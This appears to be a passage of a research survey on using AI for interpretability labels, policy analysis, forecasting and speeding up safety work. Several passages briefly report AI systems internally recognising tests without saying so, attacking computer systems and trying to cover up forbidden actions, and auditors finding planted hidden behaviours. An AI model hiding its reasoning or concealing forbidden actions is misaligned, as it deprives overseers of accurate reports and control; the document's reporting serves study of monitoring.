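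Some disagreements arose because the experts were wrong. Published work described one head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers tested the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that copied the published answer would have scored higher than one that described the head accurately.

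Claude may also have memorised some of the answers. When the researchers asked about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles. For another circuit, it guessed a mechanism close to the published one. Claude hadn't mentioned its knowledge of the Mary and John circuit during the task and usually didn't use the original paper's terms, so a reader of its explanations could easily have missed it. GPT-5, which was judging the answers, also showed signs of having memorised that circuit.

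To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Claude therefore needed at least some real evidence. Its stable accuracy before that point could mean that it was filling gaps from memory, or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

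Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to check an agent's groupings of heads without an expert's answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The agent's groups did better on this test than random ones, but usually worse than the experts'. On four of five circuits, groupings that did better on the test also tended to agree more with the published ones. The test can show that two heads belong together, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

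### Whether the labels have helped with safety

The largest AI companies have become less interested in labelling every part of a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific safety problems. Neel Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested, in which directly adjusting the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

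Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the chain of thought may miss something important. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

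Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in monitors for deployed models, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. It uses two copies of the model under study. One is trained to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description. The description covers what is happening at one moment, whereas a feature label describes what many passages have in common. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

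Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour and revealed cases in which Claude internally classified a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. This is the best evidence that text about a model's internal activity can help people find a problem in a real system. But the method requires training two copies of a large model, so the audit doesn't show that labels costing a cent or less are useful.

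The evidence for cheap labels is weaker. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery*, InterpAgent searched a small Gemma model for features related to explosives. When the researchers reversed one of these features, the model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, while its refusal of an unrelated illicit request stayed the same. The feature therefore probably contributed to the refusal, but the demonstration used only a few prompts and didn't make the model safer.

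In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their automated labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem only to hide it, and the neurons helped show how.

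That last result is the closest thing to a real safety problem that cheap labels have helped expose. It is unclear how much the labels contributed, because Shone and Dunlap also chose neurons by the passages that activated them and by their effect on the model's output. None of these studies used cheap labels to fix a safety problem.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. If that is right, labels for neurons may become more useful, because researchers could label the neurons directly without first training an autoencoder to extract millions of features. They would still have to show that the labels led them to a problem they would otherwise have missed.

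## Reading policy documents and forecasting outcomes

Models can also label policy documents cheaply. When a government asks the public about a proposed law, it may receive tens of thousands of replies, and a model can sort each one by topic for less than a penny. But sorting is only a small part of policy analysis, and models do some of the other parts much worse.

### Four kinds of policy work

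*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) divides policymaking into collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting. Suppose an official has to advise a minister on chatbots for children. Collection means finding the relevant laws, studies, speeches and public comments, and a model can search far more text than a team could read. Interpretation means understanding each document and comparing it with the others, for example to find which countries' laws set a minimum age. Synthesis means combining the findings into an overall picture. A model can produce a first version for experts to question, or look for bias in a version the experts wrote. Drafting means writing the advice or the law itself, and a model can quickly write a fluent draft and adapt it for different readers.

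Fourie and colleagues think models are perhaps most capable at drafting. This is their judgement rather than a measured result, and experience in the US Congress suggests it doesn't hold for legal text. Fluent writing also makes mistakes, including invented sources, harder to notice.

Legislatures have good reason to want help reading documents. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, her December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Beth Noveck says Congress receives more than 81 million communications a year and has too few people to read them. Its committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and the three agencies that supply Congress with research, audits and budget estimates have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Other governments have the same problem. The UK Cabinet Office estimated that 25 analysts needed three months to process a consultation with 30,000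 responses.

Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, gives examples of legislatures and cities that already use AI for this work. In 2024, the public sent Brazil's Senate 69,000 questions for witnesses at 440 hearings. Senate staff have begun using AI to group similar questions and pick out unusual ones, though they still choose which to forward. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, a free tool sorted more than 8,000 comments about the city's future growth.

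These examples show that governments find the tools usable, but not how accurate they are. Noveck also runs programmes that build such tools, and offered to adapt one for Congress. Faster reading doesn't help when the obstacle is something other than reading time. Residents of Madrid submitted over 28,000 proposals to the city's website in seven years. Each needed the support of 1% of the population to go any further, and the city enacted only one.

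### A survey of Congress for $300

In January 2026, one researcher published a survey of what every member of the US Congress had said in public about AI. It is a good example of work that hardly anyone would have paid people to do.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements and saved quotations and notes. GPT-4o then read the results and scored how seriously each member took the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work), how concerned they were that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and how much competition with China shaped their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that the member didn't mention China or think it relevant, 50 that it was one motive among several, and 100 that it was the only one. The researcher plotted the scores against an existing measure of each member's ideology.

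Running the whole process cost about $300, or 56 cents for each of the 535 members. Claude did the collection, GPT-4o did most of the interpretation, and the researcher did the synthesis.

About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The published list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and one independent, which fits the survey's conclusion that awareness of AGI isn't partisan. The scores for concern about human survival looked mostly like noise, although Democrats were a majority of the most worried members. Both parties talked a lot about China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to treat China as the only issue.

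Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, or 28% of Congress. The researcher left them out of the charts, so the findings about the parties describe only the other 384 members. The results don't show whether each excluded member said nothing about AI or said something the search missed.

The researcher checked every quotation in the published summary and many of the others. Invented quotations were rare, though at least one quotation contained a minor mistake. The scores were reasonable but noisy in spot checks. Some of the interpretation is also open to question, because a real quotation may not support the label. One member is on the AGI list because of a podcast appearance in 2023. Another is listed for predicting that AI will be among the most important technologies of the century, which someone who doubts that AGI is possible could also believe.

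At ten minutes per member, a full check would have taken about 89 hours. At $50 an hour, that would have cost about $4,460, fifteen times the cost of running the models. Ten minutes is enough to confirm a few quotations and think about the scores, but probably not to search again for statements that Claude missed.

Checking a random sample of 50 members would be much faster, taking a little over eight hours. If none of those entries had a serious error, the researcher could be 95% confident that the overall error rate was below about 6%. That would be enough to support a claim about Congress as a whole, but someone preparing to meet a particular senator should still check that senator's entry.

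The political scientists Loffredo and Yun (2025) built a more elaborate tool for similar work, an agent called CongressRA. In *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, they used it to measure legislative gridlock, the share of important issues on which Congress passes no law. The original version of this measure required a team to read more than 15,000 newspaper editorials. The agent instead searched summaries of *New York Times* articles for important issues, looked for bills on each one, and checked whether any had become law. For the Congress of 2019 and 2020, it found ten issues and laws on six of them, a gridlock score of 40%.

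That number depends heavily on how the agent defined the issues. One of the four without a law was presidential impeachment, which Congress doesn't handle by passing laws. Without it, the score would be three out of nine, or 33%. Loffredo and Yun also had to check the lists of bills by hand, because the agent didn't always filter out unrelated ones. They compared its results with those of other AI tools, but not with human readers' results for the same years. The agent listed every article and bill it used, so a reader can find such problems.

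### How accurately models sort public responses

The British government has published some of the most detailed measurements of accuracy. Its Incubator for AI, which builds software for the civil service, made a tool called Consult. A model reads all the answers to a consultation question and proposes themes, which officials edit and approve. Another model then assigns one or more of the themes to each answer. According to The London Weekly, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in two hours for £240, or about half a penny per response.

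In 2025, the team tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers looked at each answer with the themes Consult had chosen and corrected any they disagreed with. The team measured agreement with a number called F1. For a single answer,

F1 = 2 × (themes that both chose) / (themes the tool chose + themes the reviewer chose)

If Consult chooses themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, is 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8.

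Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 answers and 125 reviewers. In the main phase, the reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, and the average F1 was 0.816. In an earlier phase, two people reviewed each answer separately, and their final themes were identical for only 65% of answers, with an average F1 of 0.710. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

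The comparison is weaker than it looks, because every reviewer saw Consult's themes first. Suppose a tool labels 40 out of 100 answers wrongly, and two reviewers each notice and correct a random quarter of the mistakes. Each reviewer changes 10 labels, so the tool agrees with each of them on 90. The reviewers disagree when only one notices a mistake, which happens on 15 answers, so they agree on 85. The tool would agree with the reviewers more often than they agree with each other, even though it was wrong 40% of the time. Nothing suggests that Consult was this inaccurate, but the median check took only 19 seconds, and reviewers could easily miss some errors at that speed.

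A fairer test is to have people label the answers without seeing the tool's choices. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) used both methods to test a similar tool. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial of Consult in Scotland, which the table also includes.

| Trial | Did people see the tool's labels first? | Average F1 |
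|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, 7 questions from live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| CAT, 11 test questions | No | 0.75 |

The two CAT trials used different questions, which may explain part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.75. Even so, 0.75 is the better estimate of how closely the tool matches people who work independently. It may also be close to the best possible result, because people often disagree about which themes an answer contains. On questions where the department could compare analysts with each other, CAT generally agreed with the analysts at least as well as they agreed among themselves.

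Mistakes in single answers often cancel out over a whole consultation. When the team in the disability benefits trial ranked themes by frequency, the reviewers' corrections moved common themes by half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places. The uncorrected ranking was accurate enough to tell a minister which concerns people raised most.

The most useful answer to a consultation may come from one person who notices a flaw everyone else missed. The rankings left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, so they are little help in judging whether Consult finds such answers. Consult seems more likely to miss a theme than to invent one, since reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed.

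The list of themes matters more than the sorting of answers, because an answer can't be assigned to a theme that isn't on the list. When CAT worked without human help, it found about 75% of the themes that analysts found. The Department for Transport therefore recommends that people read a random sample of answers and correct the list, and treats checking the individual labels as optional. It estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. The remaining work includes checking the themes, managing the project and writing the report.

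### Why so few bill summaries passed

Models have done far worse at summarising legislation for Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does non-partisan research for members, tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*, 2026). Legis1, a commercial service that tracks Congress, reports that the models produced 3,000 summaries, which would mean fewer than 90 passed.

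Most of what the models wrote may have been right, even if 97% of their summaries were unacceptable. A mistake in assigning a theme affects only one label, but a CRS summary has to be right throughout because members of both parties rely on it. If a summary makes 20 statements, each with an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, only about 3% of summaries will have no faults. If the chance for each statement were 95%, about 36% would have none.

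Even so, at a 3% pass rate CRS would have to check more than 30 summaries to get one it could publish unchanged. Correcting a flawed summary might be quicker than starting again, but the published figure doesn't show how much work that would take. Some of the models were also probably out of date by the time of the hearing, and Donfried was asking for $1.6 million a year for better ones and for staff to develop them.

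CRS responded by looking for smaller tasks. In extracts published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried explained that staff had split the work of producing a summary into steps. One is finding out which bills are about to reach the House floor, so that analysts can summarise those first. A tool that did this badly would waste some of the analysts' time but wouldn't put errors into a summary.

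### When a draft costs more than it saves

Legal drafting leaves even less room for error. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text, was struggling to correct them. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* quotes the report's main complaint, from a person who had advised the office on AI, that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it themselves.

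People who know the office's work described several kinds of mistake. A model may misidentify whether a payment should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. It may define "state" as the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. It may also cite the wrong section of an existing law. Any of these mistakes could change who receives money, even though each is only a few words long.

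If checking and repairing a draft takes longer than writing one from scratch, the tool can't save money, however cheap its tokens are. Staffers who use the tool to save an afternoon may not notice, because the office's lawyers do the checking and repairs later. Congressional aides may also be unsure what they are allowed to do, as one who uses Claude told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The evidence for the complaint is thin. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials, but the central claim comes from one anonymous person, and nobody has published timings. Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, which compares only the first 60 days of this Congress with the same period in the last one. Over the first 13 months, requests rose by 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. Warren Burke, who heads the office, said in March that he was "bracing for AI to expand our workload",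 which suggests that most of the increase had yet to come. Burke also said that text from outsiders, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes much longer to review.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* reports that for much of the post-war period, members of Congress discussed the aims of a tax bill with specialist staff, who questioned them about the consequences before writing the text. By the mid-1990s, the main House tax committee wanted legal text before it began its detailed discussion. A chatbot that turns an idea straight into a bill removes what was left of that conversation with staff. TaxProf Blog suggests using AI to restore it, by having a model raise the questions an expert drafter would have asked.

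The office already has a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change existing law. It avoids the worst mistakes by returning an error when it can't place a change with confidence. A lawyer can then deal with that passage instead of searching the whole document for a mistake that looks like correct text.

### Forecasts that events can grade

Forecasting has an advantage over most policy work, because events eventually show whether a prediction was right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

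Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives a bill an 80% chance of passing by June, its score on that question is one of these:

- The bill passes: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The bill fails: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Over many questions, forecasters do best by giving the probabilities they really believe.

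The best AI forecasters are programs built around language models. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. In one autumn 2025 tournament, the prize-winning programs made about 28 calls to language models per question, and the 15 best programs spent about $1.40 per question. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind these specialised systems.

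### How models compare with expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Half of the questions come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

The gap between language models and human superforecasters has narrowed quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a Brier score of 0.117, and a year later Grok 4.20 reached 0.102. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from April 2026, found superforecasters still ahead by 0.017 and predicted that models would catch up in November.

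They did so sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on the market questions, which often concern one-off events and so depend less on looking up data. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters had led on those questions earlier in the year by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

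The superforecasters, however, last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The latest models answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with the superforecasters' past results. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

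Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters with a program that repeated this price. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the program. None had clearly beaten it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A system can therefore do very well on these questions by repeating the price, but analysts rarely have a market price for the questions they care about.

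Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes a more direct comparison by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. It compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
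| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference between the professional and bot teams was far too small to be statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. That figure implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be moderately better. Individually, four of the ten professionals did better than every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the team of the best ten bots.

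A year before publishing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, and the results had persuaded de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, that these systems were close to the best human performance.

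Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as experts on questions that will have clear answers within months. Each forecast costs a dollar or two, so an analyst could ask for hundreds, including many that nobody would have hired a team of experts to make.

### How the question affects the answer

An average over many topics can hide large differences between them. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from January to July 2025, 25 in each of six subjects. The models answered first from memory, then again after reading up to ten news extracts published before the question's date. The table shows how often two of the models were right.

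| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with news | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| Politics | 64% | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| Technology | 68% | 68% | 72% | 64% |
| Finance | 56% | 60% | 40% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 52% | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| Sports | 52% | 56% | 60% | 56% |

With 25 questions per subject, one answer changes the score by four percentage points, so most of the differences between the columns mean little. Over all 150 questions, GPT-5 got five more right with the news, and GPT-4.1 got five fewer. The differences between subjects are larger, but they may partly reflect how the questions were written, since answering "no" whenever a question asks about a dramatic event will often be correct.

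The study's examples show how extra information can make a forecast worse. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model correctly answered no, citing precedent and the difficulty of making such a change. After it was given headlines suggesting that an increase was likely, it answered yes. Another question asked whether applications for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would open in March. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its correct answer to an incorrect one.

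The study's Brier scores are less useful than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly from memory, yet its Brier score was 0.40, worse than always guessing 50%. If every "yes" had come with a probability above 50% and every "no" with a probability below 50%, its score could have been no higher than (0.88 × 0.25) + (0.12 × 1) = 0.34. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in "no" where the formula needed the probability of "yes". An analyst who asks a model for a "confidence score" could run into the same problem.

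These 2025 models lacked the search and checking of the later specialised systems, so the percentages are out of date. An analyst should still define exactly what would count as a "yes" and look at what the search returned before relying on the number.

### Questions that are hard to grade

Policy often depends on forecasts that no tournament can grade soon. An official may want to know whether a treaty will still be working in 20 years, how likely a catastrophe is, or what would happen under a law that parliament hasn't passed.

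People can't learn quickly from mistakes in long-range forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, only the near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on 38 of them, but this is little evidence of which group is right about the rest of the century.

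One response is to replace a distant question with nearer ones. In a 2026 experiment, a forecasting researcher had models break 12 broad questions about the future of AI into smaller ones that events could settle. For example, the question of whether interpretability would detect hidden misaligned thinking became whether a particular technique would reach 70% accuracy by 2027. The researcher found some of the results insightful, but thought that date was probably too early. An accurate answer to the smaller question could also be a poor guide to the larger one, because the technique could miss the deadline and succeed later, or succeed in a demonstration and fail on a more capable model.

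People have a poor record of forecasting AI progress. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament did about equally well overall, but both groups underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. For example, both thought an AI system was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. The Forecasting Research Institute also projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. They did so about four months earlier, in July, which was within the projection's margin of error.

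This makes parity with superforecasters less reassuring for AI policy. A model could match them on elections and stock prices and still have the same tendency to underestimate AI. To check for this tendency, developers would need to score its predictions about AI separately.

Rare events cause a different problem, because the Brier score barely penalises a large relative error. Suppose an accident has a true probability of 1% a year. Over many such questions, a forecaster who says 1% will average 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% will average 0.00998. The second forecaster has underestimated the risk tenfold, which could decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. But telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,000 independent questions of this kind, which don't exist for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

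Conditional forecasts are often the most useful to a policymaker, since they compare what would happen under different choices. Alexander lists them among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, giving the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The difficulty is that we can only observe the outcome under the condition that actually occurs. If a model predicts a 10% chance of a serious AI incident with a licensing law and 20% without one, and parliament passes the law, nobody will see what would have happened without it.

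An accurate conditional forecast can also be a bad guide to policy. Governments often pass strict laws because they have seen signs of danger, so incidents might be more common in countries that license AI than in those that don't, even if licensing prevents some of them. A correct forecast of this pattern could look like evidence against licensing. The analyst therefore has to ask what the law would cause as well as what usually accompanies it.

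Researchers could grade some of these forecasts using decisions that many places make separately. For example, a model could predict outcomes in 200 school districts with and without a chatbot policy, before a lottery decides which districts adopt it. Researchers would see only one outcome per district, but the lottery would make the two groups comparable, so they could check the predicted difference against the actual one. This test wouldn't work for a single national decision, such as whether to license the most powerful AI systems.

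## Whether the same tools speed up dangerous work

Reasoning tools are dual-use, meaning people can use them to help or to harm. For example, a program that gathers evidence for a minister can also gather it for a lobbyist. The third premise is that, even so, differential acceleration is possible, meaning the tools can speed up protective work more than dangerous work.

Critics worry that the tools will make AI itself advance faster, leaving less time to make it safe. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that many safety policies at AI companies already cover AI that improves AI. Critics also worry that people will use the tools to mislead the public or gain power, which could happen even if AI stopped improving today.

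### What Forethought would speed up

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes a detailed case for differential acceleration. It starts from the view that rapid AI progress is the greatest source of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The paper picks out applications with three purposes:

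| Purpose | Applications |
|---|---|
| Understanding what is coming | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with moral and philosophical questions |
| Reaching agreement | Automated negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects private information |
| Reducing particular risks | Automated AI safety research, information security, detection of dangerous pathogens |

For example, two countries might both prefer to slow down but not trust each other to do so. An AI inspector that couldn't leak secrets might let each confirm that the other was slowing down.

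Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build the profitable tools of this kind soon after they become possible, so anyone trying to bring those forward might gain only weeks or months. The gain could be many months or even years for tools that are less profitable or harder to imagine, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect it to be decades.

They argue that a few months could still matter a lot. When AI is improving quickly, a tool that uses the newest models may be far better than one that lags months behind. A short head start could also change which of two technologies arrives first. For example, laboratories might be able to screen orders for dangerous DNA before AI makes it easy to design a virus. The protective tool also has to come early enough for people to build other systems on it.

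The paper suggests four ways to gain a head start:

- **Collect data and build tests.** Researchers could save their working notes for future models to learn from, or create a benchmark for negotiation. The ideal benchmark would improve the target skill without improving much else.
- **Improve the software around the model.** This may be worthwhile even if the next model makes the software obsolete, provided it helps at a critical time.
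- **Secure computing power.** Once AI does most research, progress in a field will depend on how much computing power companies and governments give it.
- **Remove other obstacles.** A tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy protection or a trusted brand before anyone adopts it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on this, and that the share could reasonably pass half later.

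Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers the objection that any useful AI tool speeds up AI in general. A negotiation tool would probably have little effect, since it might attract investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from more central AI work. Tools that automate research are riskier, because progress in one field can spill over into another. For those, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with what the world could have done with the time lost to faster AI progress. It estimates neither, so the comparison helps in thinking about the problem but doesn't settle it.

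### Why automated experiments may not need a push

The 2025 paper recommended collecting data to help automate alignment research. Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work*, published in November 2026, is more selective, arguing that speeding up the automation of empirical research (designing and running experiments) is not a priority because it needs nearly the same abilities as automating capabilities research.

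Anthropic's automated researchers could work on capabilities instead of safety if someone replaced their honesty benchmarks with a test of coding skill. The rest of their research cycle could stay the same. AI companies have strong reasons to develop these research abilities without help from safety researchers, and anyone who speeds up their development for safety work also speeds up capabilities work.

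Cotton-Barratt would rather prepare for a time when experiments are plentiful. That means working out which numbers the agents should try to improve, a task Cotton-Barratt considers conceptual research. Automating conceptual research could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it would probably do more good than harm. AI could also work directly on making a particular system safer, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

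This argument is about which abilities to develop, and it doesn't count against using agents for alignment experiments once those agents exist. A company can then choose how much of its computing power goes to safety, even if the agents are equally good at both kinds of research.

### Which comes first

A simple model shows how much differential acceleration the case requires. Suppose that, at the present pace, a dangerous capability is *K* years away and the work needed to make it safe will take *S* years. Tools make capabilities research *b* times as fast and safety work *a* times as fast. Then

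margin = *K*/*b* − *S*/*a*

A positive margin means that the safety work finishes first. The table uses *K* = 6 and *S* = 8.

| Safety speed-up (*a*) | Capabilities speed-up (*b*) | Danger arrives | Safety work finishes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Year 6 | Year 8 | −2 years |
| 2 | 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | −1 year |
| 2 | 1.5 | Year 4 | Year 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Year 5 | Year 4 | +1 year |

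If both speed-ups equal *c*, the margin is (*K* − *S*)/*c*. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the margin's sign, so equal speed-ups never change which comes first. Doubling both speeds cuts a two-year delay to one year, but capabilities also advance twice as fast, so they get as far ahead in that year as they would have in two.

Safety work finishes first only if *a*/*b* is greater than *S*/*K*, which is 1.33 here, so some spillover into capabilities research is tolerable. If a tool doubles the pace of safety work, capabilities research can gain up to half as much extra speed before safety work finishes late. If the tool makes safety work only 1.5 times as fast, the limit is a quarter.

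The model assumes that tools can speed up every part of the work, but some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, such as passing a law or watching how a system behaves in use. Suppose the danger is eight years away and the safety work takes seven and a half years, two of them fixed, so it would finish six months early. If tools double the pace of everything else, the danger arrives in four years and the safety work takes 5.5/2 + 2 = 4.75 years, so it finishes nine months late. Capabilities research has fixed delays too, such as building data centres, and the side with more of them loses ground when everything else speeds up.

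### How much AI research agents already do

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed evidence about capabilities research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

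A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400.

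These figures don't give a value for *b*. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase isn't a pure measure of ability. Success rates also varied widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of writing the code that runs finished models. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate and the supply of computing power will limit the pace.

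The figures also don't show whether safety work gained more than capabilities work, because the success rates cover research of all kinds. OpenAI found that contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. But it linked this to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. By that account, the balance shifted because managers put more people on safety, while everyone else had access to the same agents.

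Progress in AI had already sped up before agents did this much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The timing suggests that the training methods behind today's tools also sped up AI progress, but it isn't evidence that researchers' use of the tools speeds it up further. Whether it does may become harder to determine, because METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

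### Persuading people one at a time

The worry about misuse has stronger experimental support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, offering the better ones prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each group changed participants' ratings, compared with people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

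| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
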